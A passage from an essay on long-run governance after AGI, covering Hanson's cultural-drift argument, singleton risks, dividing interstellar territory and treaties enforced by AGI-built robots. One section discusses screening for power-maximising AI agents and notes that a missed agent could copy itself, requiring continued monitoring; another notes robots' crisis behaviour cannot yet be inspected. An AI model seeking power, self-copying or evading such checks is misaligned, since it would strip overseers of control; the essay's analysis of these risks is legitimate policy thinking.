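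This fear comes from Hanson's theory of cultural drift. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, which outlines a talk he gave in 2024, he thinks selection between cultures matters more than change within them, just as selection between species matters more than selection within one. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elite. Because of wealth and peace, cultures hardly ever die, so harmful customs no longer disappear with the societies that adopt them. Meanwhile, activists keep changing the culture for reasons that have little to do with survival.

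Suppose any culture has a 5% chance per century of adopting a ruinous custom. In a world of 1,000 separate cultures, about 50 fail each century, and their neighbours can take over the land. A world with only one culture has a 36% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

Cultures would have to be fairly isolated for this to work, since a custom that spreads by imitation could ruin many at once. Hanson also judges customs by whether they help a society survive and grow, which is different from whether they are good. Ending slavery was a moral improvement whatever its effect on growth. But he is right that a society can't preserve any values if it dies out.

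Bostrom fears that competition will destroy what people value, while Hanson fears that without it societies will lose the ability to survive. A singleton would have to avoid both dangers, perhaps by letting regions compete under common rules or by directly monitoring births, skills and the quality of its institutions. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson admits that better government is the most promising cure for drift he can think of, but he expects most societies to use it for something else. He also thinks the single world culture may be temporary, since he expects separate cultures to return once people settle other stars, according to The Generalist's *Modern meditations*.

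A singleton on Earth would also control only its own region of space. Hanson estimates that it would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. A civilisation that had restrained itself for that long might lose to one that hadn't, mainly because it might have settled less space or neglected its defences. Its slower growth would matter much less by then, because both would have reached the physical limits on what they could do with their territory.

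### Partial limits

Perhaps a civilisation could ban only power-maximising agents and let everyone else compete. This would leave far more freedom than fixing a whole morality, and it would target the rivals least likely to honour an agreement. But these agents would be hard to recognise. Suppose people create a billion new AIs, of which 1,000 are power-maximising, and a test identifies both kinds correctly 99.9% of the time. It would miss one power-maximising agent and wrongly reject about a million harmless ones. The agent it missed could copy itself, so the authorities would have to keep watching after the test.

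Agents can also value power to different degrees, and competition would favour those just within whatever limit the law set. Regulators could keep adjusting the limit as agents changed, but they would then need much of the knowledge and authority that a narrow ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

A civilisation could also divide territory and let each group live as it likes. If star systems were easy to defend, groups could keep their shares without a central ruler. But MacAskill points out that the first division could then last forever. If stars went to whoever arrived first, the groups that were strongest at the start would keep nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest. There might also be little time to agree on something fairer, because sending small probes to every star in the galaxy and to every galaxy within reach would probably use only as much energy as the Sun emits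 in minutes or hours.

Shared rules would also be hard to enforce from home over such distances. Police stationed in each star system could act at once, but they would have to stay loyal for as long as the rules were meant to last.

Rival powers might instead sign treaties that AGI would enforce. Two countries could agree to build all their soldiers and police as robots loyal to the treaty, which would let both avoid a wasteful arms race. Each would need to inspect the other's robots closely enough to know what they would do in a crisis, and no existing method lets them do this. MacAskill also told Wiblin that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to build it. The members could limit one another's power, but the coalition might still dominate everyone outside it.

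A treaty could expire after, say, 50 years so that people could correct their mistakes. But if everyone knew the expiry date, each side might spend the last years preparing to win the competition that followed. Whoever benefited most from the treaty could also use those 50 years to make sure it never ended.
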